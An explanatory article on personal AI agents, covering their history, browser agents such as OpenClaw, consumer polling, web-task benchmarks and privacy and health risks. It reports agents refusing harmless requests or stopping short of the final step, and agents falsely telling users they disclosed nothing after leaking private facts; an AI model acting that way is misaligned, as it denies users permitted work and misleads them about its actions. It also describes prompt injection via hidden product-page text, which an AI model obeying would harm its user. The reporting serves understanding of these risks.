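# Personal AI agents in open online networks and their effects on society

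## What is a personal AI agent, and what is an open agent network?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts online for one person, within the authority that person has given it. It can search shops, fill in forms, book appointments, answer messages, pay bills and negotiate prices. Current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models have also become good at reading web pages and choosing what to do next. An open agent network lets agents with different makers and owners find and deal with one another without needing any one company's permission. The web already works roughly this way for pages, since anyone can publish a page and any browser can load it. People are still building the equivalent for agents.

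A personal AI agent can carry out tasks for its user, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks. A chatbot can tell her which models are reliable, but she has to do the rest. An agent can buy the machine for her. It has tools, such as a browser, so it can look up today's prices and stock. Its memory includes the width of the gap under her counter, 60 centimetres, from an earlier conversation. It also has credentials, such as her shop login and card number, and her permission to use them for this purchase.

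A personal AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then produces a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for narrow washing machines. Ordinary software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or a question for the user.

Credentials are easy to confuse with permission, but they often let an agent do more than its user agreed to. A saved card may let an agent spend $5,000 when its user had $500 in mind. An agent with the password to a mailbox can delete every message in it, even if its user only asked for a summary. Many of the problems with agents start when an agent does something that it is able to do but that nobody agreed to.

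The woman is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Her *delegation* is her grant of limited authority to the agent, such as "up to $500, one washing machine, before Friday." Others can check the delegation, and she can withdraw it. The shop may have a *service agent*, which represents a business or public body in dealings with customers or their agents. It might tell her agent that Thursday delivery costs $30 extra. A *platform agent* is a consumer agent from a company that also runs the marketplace or service where the agent acts. Amazon's shopping assistant is one when it recommends a machine on Amazon, which earns money from the sale. An *agent advocate* would serve only its user and stay independent of the platforms it deals with.

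In an open agent network, her agent might find a repair shop two streets away, ask the shop's agent whether the shop repairs her model, and book a visit, even though the two agents come from different makers and no company approved the contact. This requires *interoperability*, the ability of systems from different makers to work together through shared interfaces. An open network also exposes her agent to strangers, who may try *prompt injection*, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a dishonest seller could hide a line in a product page telling visiting agents to add a five-year warranty to the basket. This can work because the model receives both the page and the woman's request as text.

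### From software agents to language models

The idea of a personal agent is much older than the technology that made it practical. Apple's 1987 video *Knowledge Navigator*, championed by its chief executive John Sculley, showed a professor talking to an on-screen assistant that managed his calendar and calls. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, built smaller, working programs. Her article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) described agents that sorted email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended music. They learned from the user's actions, corrections and examples, and by asking other users' agents.

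Maes also let the user set two thresholds for the agent, which attached a confidence level to each prediction of what the user would do. If its confidence was above the "do-it" threshold, the agent acted alone. If its confidence was between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold, it made a suggestion and waited. Thirty years later, pollsters were asking shoppers roughly where they would set these thresholds.

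Kasbah, a marketplace that Maes and Anthony Chavez presented in 1996, let agents trade with each other. A seller gave an agent an asking price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and the agent lowered its price as the deadline approached. The trading took place inside one system that the researchers ran. Other shopping bots of the 1990s operated on the web, but they worked best for goods such as CDs and books, where copies are interchangeable and there is little besides price to compare.

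Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila sketched an open agent network in *The Semantic Web*, a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. In their scenario, Pete and his sister Lucy need to arrange physical therapy for their mother. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks for providers that are covered by their mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her home and rated well by a trusted service. It then tries to match open appointments with Pete's and Lucy's calendars. Pete dislikes the plan because the hospital is across town and he would have to drive back at rush hour, so his own agent searches again with stricter limits, using data that Lucy's agent has already gathered and shares with it. The second plan has a closer clinic and earlier times, but requires Pete to move some less important appointments.

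That story contains nearly every element of an open agent network. The obstacle was getting web pages into a form that agents could interpret. For Lucy's agent to interpret "Tue 3pm" as a free appointment and "PT" as physical therapy, the clinic had to describe its services by hand in a shared format, using terms from an ontology (a formal vocabulary that defines the meanings of terms and the relations between them). Insurers, clinics and rating services all had to do this in compatible ways. A clinic gained nothing from the work until there were agents to use it, and nobody could build a useful agent until enough clinics had done the work. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, added in his 2001 essay *Metacrap* that people are lazy about describing their own pages and lie when it benefits them. Five years after the original article, Berners-Lee, Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall acknowledged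 in *The Semantic Web Revisited* that agents were not yet used on a large scale, and argued that they could flourish only once the standards were well established.

Markup did spread where sites got something in return. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a common vocabulary for things like prices and ratings, and many sites adopted it because search engines displayed those details beside the sites' links. So sites had probably held back more because they had no reason to fill in the formats than because the formats were difficult.

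Language models removed much of the need for shared formats. A model can read a clinic's ordinary timetable, including the abbreviations and the footnote about public holidays, and turn "somewhere near Mum, not at rush hour" into a search, without the clinic having to do anything. The result is less certain, though. An agent that reads a formal record either finds the appointment or doesn't, while a language model has to interpret the page and can misread it or be fooled by it. Partly for that reason, shared formats are coming back as agent cards (machine-readable descriptions of what an agent does, how to reach it and how to verify it) and registries (directories where others can find and check agents).

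Expectations of agents grew over the same period. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues, argued that AI systems that advise people should put their users' interests first, much as lawyers must for clients. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defined an assistant as an agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. Both works treat the agent as an adviser or stand-in for the user, a larger role than sorting mail and one that requires the agent to know far more about that person.

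### Agents in the browser, and OpenClaw

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a mode in which the model clicks, scrolls and types by itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, made its agent browser, Comet, free to everyone the same month, and Google added similar features to Chrome in early 2026. Because people are already logged in to their accounts in their usual browser, an agent working there can get access to their mail, bank and shops without those businesses having to build a connection for it.

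Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published OpenClaw as open-source software in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and renamed it twice in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer. The user writes to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app, and it sends the request to a language model of the user's choice. It stores its memory in plain text files that the user can open and edit. It can run commands, operate a browser and load "skills", which are packages of instructions that other users write and share. A timer also activates it at intervals, so that it can check a mailbox or a calendar without anyone asking.

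That made OpenClaw an early popular example of an agent that belongs to its user in a fairly literal sense. The owner holds the files, can swap one company's model for another's, and can connect the agent to any service. This also means that no company vets what the owner lets the agent do. In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where such agents posted and replied to one another. Moltbook was only partly an open agent network, because its agents had many owners but the site had a single operator. In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would take over OpenClaw.

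The large companies followed with products for a much wider public. Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026. Users give it card numbers and home addresses so that it can book flights and restaurant tables, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Agentic AI*. In November, OpenAI introduced its Wallet, which lets an agent pay by card.

### How many people use agents, and how far they trust them

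Much of the polling on agents is about shopping, and people answer very differently depending on which of three things the question describes an agent doing. It can give advice, after which the person buys. It can assist with checkout, filling the basket and stopping for approval. Or it can make an unsupervised purchase, paying without asking again, perhaps under a spending limit.

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that 54% of adults had already used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. These figures describe different groups of people, because the 23% comes from a separate poll of 2,065 US consumers that the Harris Poll ran for the card network Visa (2026) on 26–28 May 2026. Between 1,028 and 1,034 people answered the payment question for each brand that Harris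 tested, which implies a sampling error of nearly three percentage points either way.

The 54% figure is harder to verify. It seems to come from a poll of more than 1,000 US adults that Morning Consult ran for Visa ahead of the 2026 holidays. But in the USA TODAY account of that poll, republished as Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026), 54% is the share of shoppers who were comfortable letting AI suggest gifts, not the share who had used it. A usage figure of that size would not be surprising, since 47% of US consumers had used AI for at least one shopping task a year earlier, according to the Morning Consult survey of 14–16 October 2025 behind Visa's *AI and digital currencies drive consumer spending trends*. "About half" is therefore a fair reading.

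Willingness to take advice from AI is high. In the 2026 holiday poll, 65% would let AI assist their shopping, and the most popular tasks were comparing prices (61%), checking availability (59%) and finding discounts (57%). But *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported that 72% of Americans in a Bank of America survey did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% in 2025. Only 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals. Some of the gap between the two polls must come from the wording, since plenty of people would let AI help but don't plan to ask it. The 23-point rise is harder to explain this way because the bank asked the same question in both years, though it has no data on whether people are using AI less.

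Most Americans seem to want AI to go no further than assisted checkout. Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US adults for Visa between 29 January and 6 February 2026, and six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval, according to Chain Store Age. Muse fits that preference because it can prepare a purchase and leave the approval to the user. The other four in ten presumably include people who would allow some small sum and people who weren't sure.

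People's trust in AI agents to make unsupervised purchases depends heavily on which organization is involved. In the same winter survey, Visa found that 28% trusted independent AI agents, 35% trusted AI enabled by a payment network, and 36% trusted AI backed by a bank. In the May poll, 61% said they would trust Visa itself to handle an agent's transactions. Visa sells payment services for agents, so it has an interest in that result. The jump from 35% to 61% more likely reflects the switch from a vague category to a familiar brand than a change in opinion between February and May. OpenAI's Wallet benefits from some of this familiarity because it connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard. The agent pays within limits that the customer sets.

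People disagree about whether this reluctance will fade. Michael Brown, an economist at Visa, told USA TODAY that people were also very hesitant to bank online before it became routine. That is a reasonable precedent for worries about security, but it fits the Bank of America answers less well. Among those who did not plan to use AI, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons, 37% said it took away the personal side of giving, and 26% distrusted the recommendations. A safer payment system would not address the objection of someone who thinks the point of giving is choosing the present. Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor at New York Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, expects AI to fit more naturally into buying groceries and household supplies. Holiday polls are a poor guide to those purchases.

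Measures of behaviour suggest that use is small but growing fast. Wahba cites a November 2026 analysis by the consultancy Bain that put AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic, and Emarketer research showing that visits to US retail sites from AI tools grew 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Among AI agents specifically, Muse dominated within weeks of its release. Mousicos reports data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse made an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests, and 84% of the requests went to product and search pages. That looks more like browsing than buying, although any shopper loads many product pages for each checkout.

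Consumers outside the United States are also reluctant when it comes time to pay. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 14,764 consumers in 14 markets, which found that worries about security and transparency made people hesitate at checkout. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research in which people were comfortable with advice, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. Practice in China has moved faster than these attitudes would suggest. Users of Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, can order food and drinks from Alibaba's Taobao and pay through its affiliate Alipay without leaving the app. Alipay counted more than 120 million transactions through its AI payment service in one week of 2026. Because the assistant, shop and payment service all come from Alibaba and its affiliate,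 users have much less need to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar company.

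## How does an agent search the web and act on websites?

In each turn of its loop, an agent picks one action. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) writes this as *aₜ ~ π(· | G, sₜ)*, where *G* is the user's task, *sₜ* is the state at step *t*, and *π* is the model, which gives each possible action a probability. The agent draws its action *aₜ* from those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can go differently. The agents in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) use ReAct, a common format in which the model also writes reasoning between actions.

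Suppose the woman with the broken washing machine asks for a new one that is at most 60 centimetres wide, costs up to $500 and arrives before Friday. The agent first plans to find machines that fit, rule out any over $500, check delivery dates and order one. It then writes search queries, gets back a list of titles and short extracts, and opens a few of the pages. From each page it takes the price, width and delivery date. It has to compare prices carefully, because one shop may include delivery while another adds $30 at checkout. If no machine meets all three conditions, the agent searches again.

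Once it has chosen a machine, the agent adds it to the basket, enters the address and pays. It should then compare the confirmation page with the original request, since the shop may have substituted another model or changed the delivery date, and report to the user. It may need to ask the user something before buying, for instance if the only machine under $500 arrives on Saturday. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and can ask a question while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for a reply before a consequential decision.

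### Three routes to a website

The most orderly route is a programming interface (API), a set of commands that a site's owner publishes for other software. The agent sends a product number and gets back labelled fields, such as a price of 479 and a stock of 3, so it has no page layout to misread. But the agent sees only what the owner chose to expose, and many sites have no API, or have one that can look up an order but not cancel it. Someone also has to write a connector for each service. While promoting a model that can use a screen instead, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that this work had been a bottleneck for agents, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

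An agent can also read a page as text, using either its HTML code or its accessibility tree, an outline of headings, buttons and labels that browsers build for screen readers. This gives it exact wording and link addresses, including some that a person wouldn't notice. It misses whatever appears only in a picture or chart, and a plain download also misses anything that loads after the page's scripts run. Some pages are so long that the agent's software has to trim them before the model reads them, and it may remove something the agent needs. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites business software in which a single page's HTML takes up 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

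The last method is to control a browser as a person would. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses a point to click or some text to type, and the software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This works on almost any site without the owner's help, and the agent can see photographs and greyed-out buttons. But it is slow, the model can click the wrong spot, and the page can change between the screenshot and the click. Some sites also block agents, and a later section discusses whether they may legally do so. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the move from downloading pages to controlling browsers made agents much harder to distinguish from human visitors.

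In an early comparison on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, an agent built on GPT-4 did better with screenshots than with text. It completed 59.1% of the tasks using screenshots and 44.3% using text, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). Newer agents often combine methods. The agent in *RMSWeb* (2026) receives both a screenshot and the page's structure, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds typed system commands to mouse and keyboard control, so an agent can process a long file without scrolling through it.

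### How often agents finish the job

Short web tasks are close to solved. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists a top score of 99.19% on the WebVoyager benchmark, from a system using Claude Fable 5. Steel.dev sells cloud browsers for agents, and many of the scores it collects come from the agents' own developers. Agents have also become good at finding obscure facts. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra answers 92.2% of the questions in BrowseComp, which OpenAI designed to have answers that are hard to find and easy to verify.

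Long tasks are harder for agents, and three benchmarks from 2026 test different kinds. Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The websites are simulated copies, so agents don't encounter the bot-blocking that real websites use.

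*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the live web with 200 tasks, many based on people's real browsing histories. One task is to plan a trip to Japan for a Canadian living in the United States, including the passport renewal, visa rules and travel insurance. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested purchases, bookings and applications on live sites. For each task, a person first identified the web request that would place the order or submit the form. A browser extension blocked that request when the agent sent it, so the agent could use the real site without placing an order or submitting a form.

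| Benchmark | Tasks | Best listed system | Fully completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 short tasks, 15 live sites | browser-control with Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | Steel.dev |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 mostly short tasks, 136 live sites | Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks, simulated sites and desktop software | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* |
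| Odysseys | 200 multi-step tasks, live sites | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | Jang and colleagues |
| ClawBench | 153 purchases, bookings and forms, 144 live sites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

The Odysseys and ClawBench scores date from April 2026, several model generations ago, and current models would probably do better. The best result on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled in about half a year, from 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June. The current figure is uncertain, because Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, lists a second run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting that completed only 31.4% of the tasks. The tasks and grading changed between the June and August releases, which may explain the gap. Neither Snorkel AI's table nor Steel.dev's includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

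Companies usually advertise higher scores that include partial credit, which OSWorld 2.0 awards based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on the tasks that work offline. Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 is also a partial score, from a run with modified tasks and grading. The same run fully completed 41.7% of tasks, as Steel.dev notes. Partial scores are useful for comparing models, but somebody still has to fix an expense claim that passes only 20 of 27 checks.

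An agent's success depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, where the tasks are mainly about finding information, but 6.5% on ClawBench, where the agent has to submit something. Part of that gap must come from the software around the model, because Zhang and colleagues ran every model on ClawBench through OpenClaw, while the 93.0% comes from GPT-5.4's own computer-use tools. The recorded runs suggest other causes too. Sites blocked the agents, sometimes after detecting unnatural typing or missing mouse movements. Some models refused harmless requests because the actions had consequences, or stopped just before the final step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest and also judged every model's runs, which could have biased the results, but human reviewers passed slightly more of its runs (34.6%) than it did.

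Sonnet's attempts cost an average of $7.51 each, or about $22 per completed task.

Agents find it harder to complete tasks that span more than one website. In *GTA* (2026), an agent succeeded on 12.5% of tasks that needed information from both Mayo Clinic and WebMD, and on 4.2% of those that combined Drugs.com with CVS Health. It did much better on single sites. An agent can get used to one site's menus, but it then has to carry what it found there to a site that works differently.

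### Consistency, and how small errors add up

An agent with an average success rate of 70% might always succeed on seven tasks in ten and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 70% chance of success on every task. The first kind of agent is far more useful, because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

Researchers distinguish the two by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, then C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) estimates the chance that *k* runs all succeed, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for which the formula gives a 1/45, or 2.2%, chance of eight successes in a row. Ten runs are too few to estimate this chance reliably. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed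 eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the original, shorter OSWorld tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs, and succeeded in all three of its runs on 61.2% of tasks. If it had had a 70% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 35% of them, so most of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. GPT-5 was less predictable. Over ten runs it solved about 78% of tasks at least once and only about 36% every time. On the remaining 42% or so, its results varied between runs, so one success would have told a user little about the next attempt.

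Vague instructions explain part of this. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. It reached 63.2% when a simulated user could explain what had gone wrong and let the agent retry up to five times. However, the simulated user knew from the scoring software that a run had failed, while a real user may not find out until the wrong product arrives.

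Agents can also be inconsistent in the steps they take and the resources they use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures both separately from success. A Princeton team has stopped adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard while it works on reliability.

Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, and at 99% per call it would have finished about 4% of the tasks. It finished between 14% and 18%, depending on how it grouped its calls. Under the same assumptions, an error rate of about half a percent per call would produce that result.

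An agent succeeds much more often if it can recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs 80% of them, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, so it completes the 50-step task about 90% of the time and the 318-step task about 53% of the time. A modest ability to catch mistakes can therefore raise the success rate more than a slightly better model would.

Real errors don't fit the formula neatly. Many are harmless, since an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. But if the agent wrongly notes the gap under the counter as 66 centimetres, it can do every later step correctly and still buy a machine that doesn't fit. The agent has to check its notes against the original request, because rereading the notes alone won't reveal the mistake. It has to do this before paying, because some orders can't be cancelled.

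The models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing errors. They were competent at clicking and typing, but they dropped constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived mid-task, and guessed when they should have asked. More time alone doesn't fix these failures. In *Odysseys*, Jang and colleagues found that success stayed near zero when they allowed agents only about 15 steps, rose between 20 and 70, and levelled off after about 80.

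### How an agent's sources shape what its user learns

An agent has to ignore nearly all of the web, which it does in stages. The wording of its queries determines which pages the search engine returns. The model opens only some of those pages and uses only part of what it opens. If the cheapest local shop ranks fortieth in the results, the woman with the broken washing machine won't hear of it, and she won't be able to tell from the agent's answer that it was left out.

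The pages used also vary between products and between runs. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) describes a comparison of Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model that found little overlap in the pages they used. The sources changed when the researchers repeated a query or changed its wording slightly. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different sources.

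Some preferences are more stable. Studies reviewed in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search engines strongly favor independent media over companies' own pages, and that their news citations concentrate on a few outlets. When an agent is researching a washing machine, the preference for independent media probably helps it judge reliability, as long as the reviewers don't depend on sales commissions. It helps less with finding the exact width, for which the manufacturer's page is the better source.

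Citations let a user check an answer only in part. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Today's systems are much stronger, so that figure is out of date, but a link can still mislead users about what an answer is based on. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates the pages that a system cites from those that contribute facts or wording. Its data include 21,143 citations from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity across 602 prompts, or about 35 per prompt, which is more than most people would open. When an agent makes a purchase, the user may get a receipt but no citations.

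Some site owners now write pages to get AI systems to choose them, a practice known as generative engine optimization. The paper that introduced it, *GEO* (2024) by Pranjal Aggarwal, Vishvak Murahari and colleagues, found that changes such as adding statistics and quotations could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. The experiment started from a fixed set of pages, so it didn't test whether the changes would help a page get retrieved. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that a more recent benchmark found most such methods ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization still worked. Other experiments got products ranked higher by inserting text into the pages that the model reads, a technique close to prompt injection.

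## What happens when an agent manages private data, health and money?

An agent shopping for a washing machine needs to know little more than the budget and the width of the space for it. To run its user's calendar, deal with her clinic and pay her bills, an agent needs her passwords, medical records and bank balance, and it has to remember much of this from week to week. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) warns that an agent with access to several of these accounts can infer things its user never told it, such as cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status.

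### Privacy

An agent can do privacy chores that most people never get round to. It can reject tracking cookies site by site, leave optional phone numbers off order forms, or switch on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks websites not to sell or share the visitor's data. It can also ask companies to delete its user's data. That became simpler for Californians in 2026, when the state opened DROP, a website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered data broker (a company that trades in personal data). But the agent needs a detailed record of its user's life to do these jobs, including details such as the old address it asks a broker to delete.

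Researchers usually judge an agent's disclosures by *contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. For example, a midwife may tell the hospital that a woman is pregnant but may not tell the woman's employer. A list of sensitive facts can't capture this difference, because the fact is the same in both cases.

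Laws and apps often rely on consent, which a user typically gives once, for a stated purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts that examined why this kind of consent works poorly for agents. If an agent gives a restaurant its user's address and the booking fails, the restaurant still has the address after the agent moves on to another. If the user withdraws her consent halfway through a task, other agents may continue because the withdrawal hasn't reached them. Some uses of data also emerge only during the task. When a user turns down an agent's suggestion to go for a run, the agent learns something about her physical state, and an agent that schedules pet-care deliveries can infer when the house is empty.

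The experts disagreed about whether contextual integrity works any better. Some would discard it because there are no settled norms yet for what agents may pass on. Others think the idea is sound and only needs new methods. Most tests of agents' discretion are based on the second view, since someone has to decide in advance which facts belong in which message.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios specified what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. Twelve agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. That average is a poor guide to how often agents leak in everyday use, because a search program had selected scenarios in which other agents both finished the task and leaked.

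The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused or dodged 41.9% of the requests. Opus leaked more often when it had to operate the apps itself, in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one of these runs, the user wanted to send Nora a status update with the remaining tasks, and Opus sent the entire to-do list, including the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner.

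An agent's clicks also give websites information about its user. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) sent agents to the live Amazon and eBay sites with requests full of background, such as a search for cheap glucose test strips from a shopper who also mentioned a divorce. On Amazon, one agent running GPT-4o explicitly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation, and 182 times in typed text. Some of these leaks were trivial. For example, the researchers counted a click on a Bluetooth product as oversharing, even though the shopper had said she wanted strips with Bluetooth.

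The same researchers also tried ten prompts on three commercial browser agents. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's agent shared only the relevant details, but Perplexity's Comet pasted a whole forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. The test was small. Two of the four authors work for Brave, and a third did the research as an intern there.

Telling agents to keep private facts to themselves doesn't reliably stop them from revealing those facts through the options they choose. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) began every session with the instruction "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The agent then read a private fact on one website, such as the user's role in a trade union, and did a task on a second site. For example, it might register the user for an event, either through the union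 or without naming any organization. In 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, agents picked the option that matched the private fact, although a neutral option worked just as well. Agents that had not read the fact chose the neutral option 87.2% of the time.

Some of the matching choices were arguably helpful, since a person on a Plus subscription probably wants the Plus help page. The false assurances in the final reports are harder to excuse. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. The websites were simple mock-ups. The agents also protected some secrets much better than others, revealing the user's bank or health provider less than three percentage points more often than agents that had never seen the fact.

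Memory makes an agent more useful but also more likely to leak sensitive facts. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that store facts between conversations. An agent without memory wrote a helpful message in 34% of tasks and leaked sensitive facts in 3%. With HippoRAG, the most helpful system, it wrote a helpful message in 95% of tasks and leaked in 72%. The researchers then gave their own system, MilaMem, a filter that passed on sensitive facts only when the task clearly needed them. Leaks fell from 58% to 32% of tasks, while helpful messages fell only from 75% to 70%.

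Users can't count on an agent to delete information when asked, either. MilaMem, the best of the systems tested, carried out 47% of deletion requests. Three others carried out none, though the researchers' software hadn't connected to one of their delete functions. Even MilaMem only hides deleted facts from searches and keeps them in a raw log.

Leaks also happen outside the laboratory. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook, the forum for OpenClaw agents, with their owners' Twitter accounts. In the forum's first week, 34.6% of the agents posted sensitive personal information about their owners. The study's definition of sensitive information ranges from occupation to health and finances, so many of these posts were probably harmless. Agents that were more like their owners in topics and style were slightly more likely to leak, perhaps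 because both the resemblance and the leaks come from what an agent learns in everyday use.

Privacy instructions have helped in some tests and backfired in others. When Goel and Gurevych made agents state, before writing a message, who the recipient was and what that person should see, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and more of the messages were complete. Roh and colleagues told an agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information, and its oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, although they tested only 13 fictional users. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of agents that coordinate for several people, also found that privacy instructions could increase partial disclosure. Asking an agent a specific question about the recipient may work better than giving it a general warning.

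Keeping irrelevant data away from the agent is safer than either. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant details from requests in advance, the agent could not leak them, and its success rate rose by as much as 17.9 percentage points in some groups of tasks.

### Health

To book an appointment, an agent needs its user's calendar and often her login to the clinic's patient portal, which may also give it access to her test results and her messages to doctors. To file an insurance claim, it needs her bills and diagnoses. It can give better advice on symptoms if it has more of her medical history. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. But an agent may also bring up these records where they don't belong, such as in a loan application. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for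 helpfulness can make models worse at judging where private information belongs.

In the *GTA* tests, agents had trouble with health errands that involved several websites. Medication reminders are much easier, but a phone alarm can handle those. An agent becomes useful when a hospital letter changes the dose, but if it misreads the letter, it will repeat the wrong dose every day until somebody notices.

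Insurance appeals look more promising. KFF, a health policy organization, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers on HealthCare.gov denied 19% of in-network claims and that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials. Insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that patients appealed. An agent could gather the paperwork and draft an appeal in minutes. Its appeals would probably succeed less often than today's appeals, because the few people who appeal now tend to have strong cases.

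In a randomized trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the models needed, which makes symptom advice difficult. The models are now old, but people will still leave things out. An agent that could read its user's records would start with some of the missing facts, which is a good reason to give it access.

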